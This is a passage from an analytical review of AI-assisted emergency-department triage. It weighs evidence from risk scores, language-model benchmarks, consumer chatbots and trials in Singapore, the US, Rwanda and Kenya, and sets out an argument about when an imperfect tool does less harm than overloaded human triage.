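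Upward-only and two-way adjustment both improve greatly on the usual scale, with only a small gap between them, but they affect the waiting room very differently. Upward-only adjustment puts more people in P1, where they compete with the patients already there, while two-way adjustment moves many people into P3 and P4. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues prefer the two-way version for this reason, as part of a wider ethical case for introducing the score.

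The two-way version would move many patients to a lower priority. Xie and colleagues found that most patients scored between 16 and 24, which is below the cut-off. According to Chia, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a retrospective study by Yvonne Wong, a medical student who led the project on the combined scale, indicated that almost half the patients could safely move from P1 or P2 to P3 or P4. But those patients survived after nurses had put them in P1 or P2 and doctors had seen them promptly, so we can't tell from the records whether they would have survived with slower treatment. Both the man with the internal bleed and the man with testicular torsion would count as safe to move down if surgeons had reached them in time.

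The cut-off of 26 also implies a judgement about how bad a missed death is compared with a false alarm. It best balances sensitivity (the share of deaths that the score flags) against specificity (the share of survivors that it does not flag). Because about 5.4% of the patients in Xie and colleagues' test group died within 30 days, giving the two shares equal weight treats one missed death as roughly as bad as 17 false alarms. A hospital that thought a missed death was worse than that would choose a lower cut-off, and Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues accept that local guidelines might require one.

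The improvement over the nurse's scale also depends on how far ahead the score looks. In 42,676 emergency admissions from 2016, Xie and colleagues compared the 30-day version of SERP with the national scale:

| Outcome | SERP | National scale |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 2 days | 0.821 | 0.796 |
| Death within 7 days | 0.826 | 0.750 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.823 | 0.680 |

SERP's advantage is small for deaths within two days, which a patient's place in the queue is most likely to affect, and the margins of error overlap. Most of its lead is in predicting deaths weeks later. Some of those patients might have lived with earlier treatment, but many would have died of a long illness however quickly a doctor saw them.

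Xie and colleagues built the score only on patients whom the hospital admitted, which leaves out everyone sent home from the emergency department. *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)* later tested the score on 285,523 adult visits to a hospital in Seoul, whether or not the patient was admitted. The area under the curve for death within 30 days was 0.803, against 0.729 for the Korean triage scale. This result, in another country with different patients, is good evidence that the score does rank patients by risk. Nobody yet knows whether using it helps patients. The Singapore team proposed a six-month silent trial, in which a computer calculates the score for each arriving patient but the nurse never sees it. This would test the predictions on new patients at no risk to them, but it could not show how nurses respond to the score.

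### Three hospitals, before and after

Taylor and colleagues, in *NEJM AI*, studied the tool in use at the three American departments. They compared visits in the 180 days before each hospital introduced it with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 in all. Among patients who turned out to be critically ill, the share whom nurses correctly rated as urgent rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. For every 100 such patients, nurses rated about four more correctly and still missed 17.

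A tool can always catch more critically ill patients by rating more people as urgent, but that does not seem to have happened here. Levin and colleagues, whose own study concerns the hospitals' finances, give the number of patients at each level:

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

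Nurses rated almost exactly the same number of patients at levels 1 and 2 in both periods, although there were nearly 8,000 more visits in the second. The typical stay also shortened, from 311 minutes to 292. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

The study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the result. The two half-years fall in different seasons, with different illnesses, and hospitals began introducing the tool in the second year of a pandemic. Nurses newly trained on a system may also take more care for a while. The definition of critical illness includes admission to intensive care, so if doctors sent fewer borderline patients there in the second period, the remaining critically ill patients would be sicker on average and easier to spot. The percentage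 would then rise without any improvement in triage. Comparing hospitals that had the tool with hospitals still waiting for it in the same months would remove some of these doubts.

Despite these weaknesses, the result is some evidence that the tool works, because the number of urgent ratings stayed level while the number of correct ones rose. But Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher, and Taylor is a co-author of Levin's study, so an independent test would be very useful.

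### What the pooled studies add

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 27 studies, only four of which could be combined. All four studied adults in emergency departments, with critical illness or deterioration as the outcome. The software's pooled area under the curve was 0.874. Conventional triage reached between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies, and the software did better in each, by 0.065 to 0.120.

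The four studies date from 2018 to 2021, so the pooled figure describes risk models from before hospitals had access to modern language models. The studies' results also differed by more than chance would explain. Ashour and colleagues estimate that the figure in a new hospital would probably lie between 0.803 and 0.922. The top of that range is excellent, but the bottom is only slightly above what conventional triage achieved in the best of the four comparisons.

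They also modelled the possible effect of better ranking in a department with 10,000 visits. AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more people. They calculated these figures by multiplying published error rates by an assumed share of critically ill patients, typically 5–10%, and did not observe them in a hospital. On the same assumption, the improvement Taylor and colleagues reported would mean about 22 to 43 more critically ill patients rated correctly per 10,000 visits, which is a similar number. But Taylor's hospitals didn't see the rise in urgent ratings that the model predicted.

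For comparison with the 12 to 38 patients, the error rates in the Kaiser Permanente audit come to about 330 undertriaged and 2,890 overtriaged visits per 10,000. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such software would prevent a modest share of the serious errors and slightly increase the less serious ones. For the patients affected, this could decide whether they get a bed or have to wait.

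Ashour and colleagues used a checklist to assess 14 prediction-model studies and judged six to have a high risk of bias, seven an unclear risk and only one a low risk. The main problems were in the statistical analysis, including too little reporting of calibration and too little testing in other hospitals. Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, used the same checklist on another set of 14 studies and rated eleven as low risk. Part of the gap must come from the choice of studies, but a checklist that gives such different results when different reviewers use it is not a very firm basis for trusting a tool. Mohamed and colleagues are still no more optimistic, because only three of their 14 studies reported calibration, which the thresholds depend on, and only five tested the model on patients from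 elsewhere.

Decision support is based on the assumption that a nurse and a program together do better than either alone, which isn't always true. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a two-month study at seven New York hospitals, with nearly 50,000 visits and more than 500 nurses. Researchers compared the nurses' predictions of who would need admission with those of a model trained on more than a million earlier visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. Admission is easier to predict from records than urgency is, and average accuracy can hide the rare cases in which an experienced nurse sends a patient straight in because he looks grey. Still, a hospital can't assume that having a nurse sign off on a recommendation makes it more accurate.

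### Language models that read notes

Risk scores need structured numerical data, but much of what a nurse knows is expressed in sentences. An early result with language models was promising. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that used records of 251,000 adult visits. A model extracted symptoms from clinical notes to judge which patients needed treatment first, and it did as well as a physician. This was probably easier than judging patients on arrival, because clinical notes can include what a doctor learned after triage.

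Later tests have used the information staff had at triage, and the results are much weaker. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, with vital signs where doctors had recorded them, and had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index. The researchers compared these levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had given at the time.

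Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It gives larger disagreements more weight, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as being one level off.

| Model | Agreement with physicians (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
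| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, so even the best models only just reached it. All seven tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians had. They erred in different directions when predicting who needed admission, so a hospital would have to test a model to know which kind of error to expect. Qwen 3 predicted admission for many patients whom the physicians sent home, while GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who were admitted.

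Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, ran a similar test on all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Agreement with specialist nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest agreement, which approached that usually found between two human raters, came from prompting a model to work through the triage scale step by step. The prompt affected agreement more than the model's size or design did. This suggests that some of the poor results elsewhere, including those in Greece, where every model received the same general prompt, were partly due to the prompts.

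Benning and colleagues found two other problems that better prompts may not solve. The models were overconfident, with an average gap of between 10 and 36 percentage points between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy. Their output also varied substantially in 23% of cases when the researchers repeated the test, so a patient's triage level, and therefore their place in the queue, could depend partly on chance.

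All such comparisons treat the human rating as the right answer, but human ratings are often wrong. In the Kaiser Permanente audit, nurses gave about 32% of patients a level that was too high or too low, so a program that was always right would have matched them on only about 68% of visits. In Greece the best exact match was 61.7%. Physicians with yearly training may well be more accurate than the nurses in the audit, but some of the "errors" in these studies must be cases where the model was right. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which also tests whether a patient's race or sex changes the answer, partly avoids this problem. It uses three sets of cases: American hospital records with the nurse's first rating, Korean records that experts re-rated afterwards, and worked examples from the scale's official handbook. Expert ratings made afterwards are more reliable, although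 experts who know the outcome can judge a case better than anyone could have at the triage desk.

The models in the Greek study are already old. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on urological emergencies such as testicular torsion. The test is useful because it deliberately includes atypical cases with misleading clues, but its 50 written cases from one specialty can't replace a comparison on tens of thousands of real arrivals. It would be unwise to conclude from the 2026 studies on real patients that current models are as weak as GPT-5 Instant, or to assume that they have improved enough.

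### Chatbots that people consult at home

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026, and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the chatbot between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching care. For each of the 960 prompts, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians had agreed on the right answers.

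The headline result was that the chatbot undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies, which is 33 answers out of 64. All 64 answers concerned just two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs. Their supplementary data give the results for each illness:

| Emergency | Undertriaged with test results and vital signs | Undertriaged with symptoms only |
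|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six, the chatbot undertriaged in 33 of its 192 answers, or 17%, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. Neither 17% nor 51.6% is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because adding one more illness would change either figure a lot. The chatbot did well when the danger was obvious, but most people would call an ambulance for those symptoms anyway. It did badly when the patient was getting worse but could still talk in full sentences, and the man with the slow internal bleed is this kind of patient.

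The tool also overtriaged 64.8% of the cases that needed no care, mostly by recommending an ordinary appointment. It sent none of them to the emergency department. When the researchers included a remark by family or friends that made light of the symptoms, borderline cases were more likely to get a different rating (13.3% against 3.3%), usually a less urgent one. In one case involving suicidal thoughts, all 16 answers directed the person to a crisis line when the prompt described only symptoms, but none of the 16 did when the prompt also included test results. Race and sex made no detectable difference.

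One criticism of the test is that it didn't resemble a conversation. The prompt required a single-letter answer, told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that language models behave differently when they must pick a letter than when they answer freely. It concludes that the format affects the results, but that natural conversation doesn't cure the errors on its own. The ban on questions can't fully explain the errors in the asthma case, because the version with test results already contained the warning signs, including a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, and 13 of 16 answers were still too low in urgency.

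Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health probably performs worse in real use than in their test. The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* quotes their reasoning that ordinary users, who describe their symptoms incompletely, are unlikely to get better advice than people with clean clinical information. Their data partly contradict this. For the two slow-building emergencies, the undertriage rate was 56% with test results and 47% without them. The numbers are small, so the difference may be chance, but reassuring test results may sometimes have made the advice worse. The argument is more convincing for users who leave out the key symptom.

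Older symptom checkers, which follow fixed rules, have a longer record. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues published in October 2026, found only four studies of triage tools with real patients in general practice, none of which involved machine learning or a language model. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage from 8% to 29%. The rate of "safe" triage ranged from 81% to 97.6%, but the studies defined safety so differently that these figures are hardly comparable. The tool with the 97.6% rate, tested on 877 patients in Finland, gave the same advice as a nurse only 53.7% of the time and undertriaged 17.2% of patients. Its safety rate was high because most of the undertriaged patients were still sent to some kind of suitable care. Reviewers examined 21 critical assessments individually and found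 no patient whose safety had suffered.

Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and found a safe triage rate of 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. That interval is so wide that the tools could be very good or dangerous. Millions of people already use such systems. In England, patients submitted 8.3 million online consultations to general practices in October 2025 alone.

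### Diagnosis and triage

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested diagnosis rather than triage. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 80% of the more typical emergency cases, against 47% for the physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right in 83%, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

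These results are striking, but diagnosis is a different task from triage. Doctors can take hours and a series of tests to diagnose one patient. Triage takes a few minutes, usually happens before any tests, and is about how long a patient can wait compared with the others. Choosing the right triage level often doesn't require a diagnosis. A nurse who can't tell whether crushing chest pain comes from a heart attack or a torn aorta should still send the patient in immediately. A system that orders tests to find the cause also uses the scanners and laboratory staff that triage exists to ration.

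A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the right triage level. In several of the ketoacidosis answers, ChatGPT Health correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which is by definition an emergency, and still recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. More medical knowledge wouldn't have prevented this error, which came after the diagnosis, in deciding how soon the patient should be seen. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test for patient-facing systems is how they perform in real triage, where he thinks clinicians still have the advantage.

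### Missing evidence on patient outcomes

Almost every figure so far measures agreement, ranking or the rating a patient received, rather than whether patients survived and recovered. Of the 14 studies Mohamed and colleagues reviewed, none was prospective or randomised, and only one showed a direct improvement in care, a reduction in missed heart tracings. None of the four studies in the primary-care review assessed adverse events. Some researchers have reported lower mortality with AI-supported triage than with the Manchester system, but without randomisation it is hard to separate the software's effect from differences between the patients.

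Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues give practical reasons why a conventional trial of SERP would be difficult. In Singapore, two senior physicians would have to certify each waiver of consent, which is hardly feasible in a busy department. Seeking consent takes time, and the sickest patients are least likely to give it. These objections apply mainly to trials that randomise individual patients. Researchers could instead randomise whole hospitals or weeks. The one randomised trial in Ashour and colleagues' review, of telephone triage, randomised groups rather than individual patients.

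A harder problem is that a trial would need to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. The most favourable modelled figure is 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits. If about one in ten of those patients survived as a result, the tool would prevent roughly four deaths per 10,000 visits. If about 380 patients per 10,000 die within 30 days, as in the Korean study of SERP, a trial would need around 3.6 million visits in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that counted only deaths among critically ill patients could be much smaller, though still large. A tool could therefore prevent or cause a meaningful number of deaths across a country without any single hospital being able to notice.

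A tool's accuracy also becomes harder to measure once staff act on its predictions. If a high score brings a patient to a doctor quickly and the patient survives, the prediction counts as a false alarm, so a useful tool can look inaccurate. Where doctors withhold scarce treatment from patients with high scores, a tool can look more accurate than it is. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that a patient denied treatment after being wrongly judged too likely to die will probably die, and the prediction will then count as correct.

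## The case for using an imperfect tool in an emergency

Researchers have not yet shown that AI triage saves lives, but a hospital with a full waiting room has to put its patients in some order today. The argument for using an imperfect tool has four premises:

1. The hospital can't treat everyone at once, so it will sort patients somehow.
2. The right comparison for a way of sorting is the baseline, meaning what would really happen to these patients without it, and not ideal care.
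3. The tool does less harm than the baseline.
4. A hospital may use whichever available method does the least harm.

It follows that the hospital may use the tool. If "may" becomes "must" in the last premise, using the tool becomes a duty.

Hardly anyone disputes that sorting is unavoidable, and doing nothing also produces an order. Suppose the earthquake hospital has six triage nurses who each need five minutes per patient. In three hours they examine 216 of the 400 casualties. The other 184 wait in an order that depends on where their stretchers ended up or how loudly their relatives shout. A hospital that refuses the software because it makes mistakes has to justify using that order instead of the software's.

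The premise about the baseline needs more care, because "what would really happen" can be described in several ways. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) compares an AI system with the best human reasonably available. This rules out comparing it with a hospital's most careless nurse or with a famous specialist who is asleep at home. The paper adds that in practice the comparison would often be with whoever the system replaced. For the cost-cutting hospital, that includes the nurses whose posts it cut, not only the two who remain.

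The last premise adds up harms to different people. A tool that misses 25 fewer critically ill patients than the nurses do might catch 60 whom the nurses would have missed and miss 35 whom they would have caught. The families of those 35 could truthfully say that a nurse would have rated their relative correctly. A defender can reply that the families of the 60 would have the same complaint if the hospital refused the tool. Since nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, every arriving patient runs a lower risk with the tool. This reply is convincing unless the errors fall mainly on people whom the hospital could have identified, such as one ethnic group.

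### Weighing misses against false alarms

An inequality makes the comparison with the baseline more precise. The tool is better if:

(misses avoided × harm of a miss) + harm avoided by faster sorting > extra false alarms × harm of a false alarm

A miss here means undertriage of a critically ill patient, and a false alarm means overtriage.

Leaving speed aside, the test is whether the harm of a false alarm, as a fraction of the harm of a miss, is smaller than the number of misses avoided divided by the number of extra false alarms. Ashour and colleagues modelled 12 to 38 misses avoided and 45 to 120 extra false alarms per 10,000 visits.

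| Case | Misses avoided | Extra false alarms | A false alarm must do less than this share of the harm of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable ends of the ranges | 12 | 120 | 0.10 |
| Near the middle | 25 | 80 | 0.31 |
| Most favourable ends | 38 | 45 | 0.84 |

In the middle case, the tool is the better choice if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In the least favourable case, a miss has to be ten times as bad. Ashour and colleagues assume in their cost model that a miss is worse than a false alarm. This is surely right, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the tool is the better choice in any row of the table.

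In the middle case, the gain, measured in misses prevented, is 25 − 80r, where r is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If r is 0.1, the tool does as much good as preventing 17 misses with no added false alarms. If r is 0.5, it does as much harm as 15 additional misses. SERP, the Singapore risk score, uses a cut-off that counts a missed death as roughly as bad as 17 false alarms, which makes r about 0.06. At that value the gain is positive in every row.

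### False alarms in a full department

The ratio r depends on how full the department is, because a false alarm does very little harm when beds are free. If the software rates a man with indigestion as a possible heart attack, he takes a bed nobody else needs in a quiet department, but in a full one he takes a bed somebody else was waiting for.

Suppose each false alarm takes 20 minutes of a doctor's time and delays everyone behind that patient by 20 minutes. Suppose also that one in 30 of the people behind is critically ill but rated too low, which is close to the 3.3% undertriage rate in the Kaiser Permanente audit. Finally, suppose that a miss makes a critically ill patient wait two hours too long, and that harm rises in proportion to the delay.

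| People pushed back | Extra waiting by critically ill patients, on average | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 minutes | 0.02 |
| 30 | 20 minutes | 0.17 |
| 60 | 40 minutes | 0.33 |

With 60 people behind, r passes 0.31 and the tool becomes the worse choice in the middle case, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The calculation also leaves out everyone in the queue who isn't critically ill. Some philosophers would approve, because they think no number of small delays can be as bad as a death, but someone who counts every hour of pain in the waiting room would get a higher r.

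The longer queue also makes each miss worse. If the wait for a wrongly rated patient doubles from two hours to four, r falls back to 0.17. A sicker crowd, such as the one after an earthquake, similarly has two opposing effects, because more of the people pushed back are in danger but the tool also has more critically ill patients to catch.

These effects stop cancelling out once further delay can do a patient no more harm. If a man with an internal bleed will die after two hours, waiting four hours is no worse for him than waiting two, but each false alarm delays more people as the queue grows. Leaving speed aside, the case for the tool is therefore weakest where the queue is longest and patients deteriorate fastest.

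### Speed, cost and lower standards

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring think an AI system can be worth using even when it is less accurate than the humans it replaces, and speed is one of their two reasons. Their main example is Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection) a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. They put the worldwide death rate from sepsis at roughly 30%, and say each hour treatment is delayed raises the risk of death by about 8%.

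They illustrate the point with 100 hospital patients. The table uses the version of their example in which the numbers add up, and assumes that every patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed dies.

| | Doctors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, who die | 5 | 10 |
| Correctly diagnosed, but too late to survive | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

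The paper also describes all 100 patients as having sepsis and says the system detects 80 of them. On that reading, there could be no false alarms, and 20 patients could die with the system, compared with 15 with the doctors. The example therefore depends on how many cases the system misses as well as on its speed.

In the version that works, the system misses five more patients than the doctors do, but its speed saves ten. The net gain of five lives easily outweighs the harm of five extra false alarms, since a false alarm here means someone gets antibiotics and fluids they didn't need.

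Mainz and colleagues set two conditions for putting speed before accuracy. A slow decision must have very bad consequences, and unnecessary treatment must be acceptable compared with late or no treatment. Emergency triage clearly meets the first condition, but it is much less clear that it meets the second, because giving a patient unnecessary priority in a full department takes a bed and a doctor from another patient who needs them. Speed is a better argument for software that triages the 184 unsorted casualties than for software that rates patients a nurse would have reached in ten minutes.

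Their other reason is that a cheaper system frees money, which a health service can use to help more people than the lost accuracy harms. They add that accuracy must not fall too low and that the savings must produce a net medical benefit for other patients. They also acknowledge that many people will reject some trades that raise total health, such as accepting slightly worse detection of stomach cancer to fund better care for broken ankles. Mainz and colleagues don't decide whether that trade is permissible, but they say their argument applies at least where a hospital accepts lower accuracy for less severe conditions in order to do better on more severe ones.

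A hospital that judges both nurses and software by the harm they do applies the same standard to both, so it is misleading to call this a lower standard for machines. A less accurate method can do less harm because accuracy, which Mainz and colleagues define as the share of predictions that are correct, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the middle case above, the tool makes 25 fewer errors of one kind than conventional triage and 80 more of the other, a net increase of 55 errors per 10,000 visits. It is therefore less accurate, but it still does less harm if r is below 0.31, even with no advantage in speed or cost.

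### Overloaded nurses and long waits

The baseline is often a nurse with too many patients. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments*, the protocol for the RemEDy study, cites rates of wrong triage between 14.5% and 33%. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe how a busy department makes nurses' decisions worse. Noise and interruptions distract them, and when the waiting room is crowded, they may rate patients as more urgent because of an unconscious pressure to clear it. If so, crowding leads nurses to raise false alarms too, and a tool might add fewer than 80 false alarms when compared with overloaded nurses. That would help the case for the tool, provided that it stays accurate under the same crowding.

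*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that directly compared patient outcomes in a busy department, which is rare in this field. The trial randomised 18,000 adults in Istanbul to AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI support than with the Manchester system, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

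These results are hard to believe, though they would be a very strong argument for the tool if they were right. The confidence interval around the odds ratio (0.32 to 0.47) is narrow, which requires a large number of deaths. If it comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, about 6% of the Manchester patients died before leaving the department. In the Seoul hospital that tested SERP, only about 3.8% died within 30 days. Perhaps the Istanbul patients were much sicker, or the analysis was more complicated. Until another hospital repeats the trial, it would be unwise to rely on an effect several times larger than the modelled figures could explain.

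Other patients already face long waits, whoever sorts them. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues report that the median wait for admission in Singapore's hospitals ranges from one hour to over 28, depending on the day and the hospital. Ashour and colleagues reviewed services in which clinicians assess patients by phone or video, and found that the share who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points in busy departments. That is 200 to 800 people per 10,000 visits, far more than the 12 to 38 misses that better ranking might prevent. Most of those who leave are probably not in danger, so the two numbers don't measure the same kind of benefit. Still, shorter waits may matter more than slightly better ranking, though these services relied on clinicians rather than AI to assess patients.

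### No clinician at all

The comparative argument looks strongest where patients would otherwise see nobody. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. He writes that these countries have too few doctors and no realistic prospect of training enough, so the choice is often "between AI-assisted care and no care at all".

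Rwanda is a natural test of this argument because it had about 1,200 doctors for some 12 million people in 2019 (MobiHealthNews, *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda*). The British company Babylon ran a national telephone service there called babyl. Patients dialled a short code, a nurse triaged them by phone, and a doctor then called (Amref, *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas*, 2019). Babylon later added AI triage. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that assessed patients' complaints and booked appointments with remote physicians according to severity. By July 2023 babyl had 2.5 million registered users, over a third of Rwandan adults (*Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*).

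Alamoudi and colleagues count nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. "AI-supported" overstates AI's role, since nurses were doing the triage when that period began. The consultations also ended with a clinician, so the service provides no evidence on how AI triage affects patients who have no one else to consult.

Without babyl, users could usually still have received care. Rwanda has about 500 health centres, which deal with around 80% of the country's disease burden, and babyl operated through most of them. For many users, the realistic alternative was to travel to a health centre and wait there.

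A study with standardised patients (people trained to present the same illness to different providers) compared babyl with in-person care. According to ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, babyl's clinicians prescribed 15–40% fewer unnecessary drugs and ordered 70% fewer unnecessary laboratory tests, and their consultations were 30% shorter. The study is good evidence for remote clinicians, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI triage.

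Remote care also had limits. *Digital Health in Response to COVID‐19 in Low‐ and Middle‐income Countries* reports that 75% of babyl's medical consultations counted as treatable remotely, which leaves a quarter that did not. In interviews and focus groups with 192 people, Furere and colleagues found that users valued convenience and shorter waits, while health workers worried about diagnosing patients without a physical examination. Older and rural people had the most trouble with digital skills and smartphone access, and they are also the most likely to live far from a clinician.

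#### The Penda Health trial

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has produced better evidence on AI in a health system with few doctors. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. A language model called AI Consult checks the officer's notes as they are typed into the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for minor concerns and red for serious ones, and the officer decides what to do. Korom and colleagues studied the tool with OpenAI, whose model it uses, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, their main result was that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics.

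Fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients, so a separate team ran a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed and dying.

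| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

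A panel of family physicians judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases, and the panel thought most of the officers' decisions on whether to follow it were unjustified. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems, so a current model might do better.

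The average effect does not show what happened to individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. The tool depended on Njeri's examination of the child.

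The trial is weak support for triage by software in an emergency. Its baseline was a trained clinical officer, and it excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. If that is right, poor care is a more common baseline than no care, and the choice Vota describes is less typical than he suggests.

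Chris Zielinski, commenting on Vota's article, argues that AI can't take responsibility for its errors, so a trained person has to manage it. He asks what the staffing benefit is if a physician must always be present. Penda's answer is that the person present doesn't have to be a physician. But someone still has to be there, and neither babyl nor Penda shows what happens when nobody is.

### SERP without a randomised trial

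Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues apply the comparative argument to SERP. They think Singapore can begin using it after a silent trial, without a randomised one, as long as hospitals keep evaluating it. They don't think AI deserves special suspicion, because emergency departments already rely on tired people and fallible scales. They ask whether SERP's risks are reasonable by comparison. They add that postponing a useful tool lets existing problems continue.

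Besides the difficulty of getting consent, they give three reasons against a randomised trial. Nurses' judgement is part of triage, so a trial that leaves it out would not show how nurses use the score. Triage considers more than the risk of death, so comparing SERP with the national scale would not test either fairly. Running the trial could also slow triage.

The first two reasons are good objections to a trial of SERP alone against the national scale, but nobody proposes to use SERP alone. The choice is between the scale and the scale adjusted by SERP, and a trial could compare those two, with nurses using their judgement in both groups. Penda's trial had this design. It randomised clinicians, left them free to ignore the tool, and kept the researchers who followed up the patients unaware of which group each patient was in. The worry about delay is more serious, but like the consent problem,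 it applies mainly to randomising individual patients.

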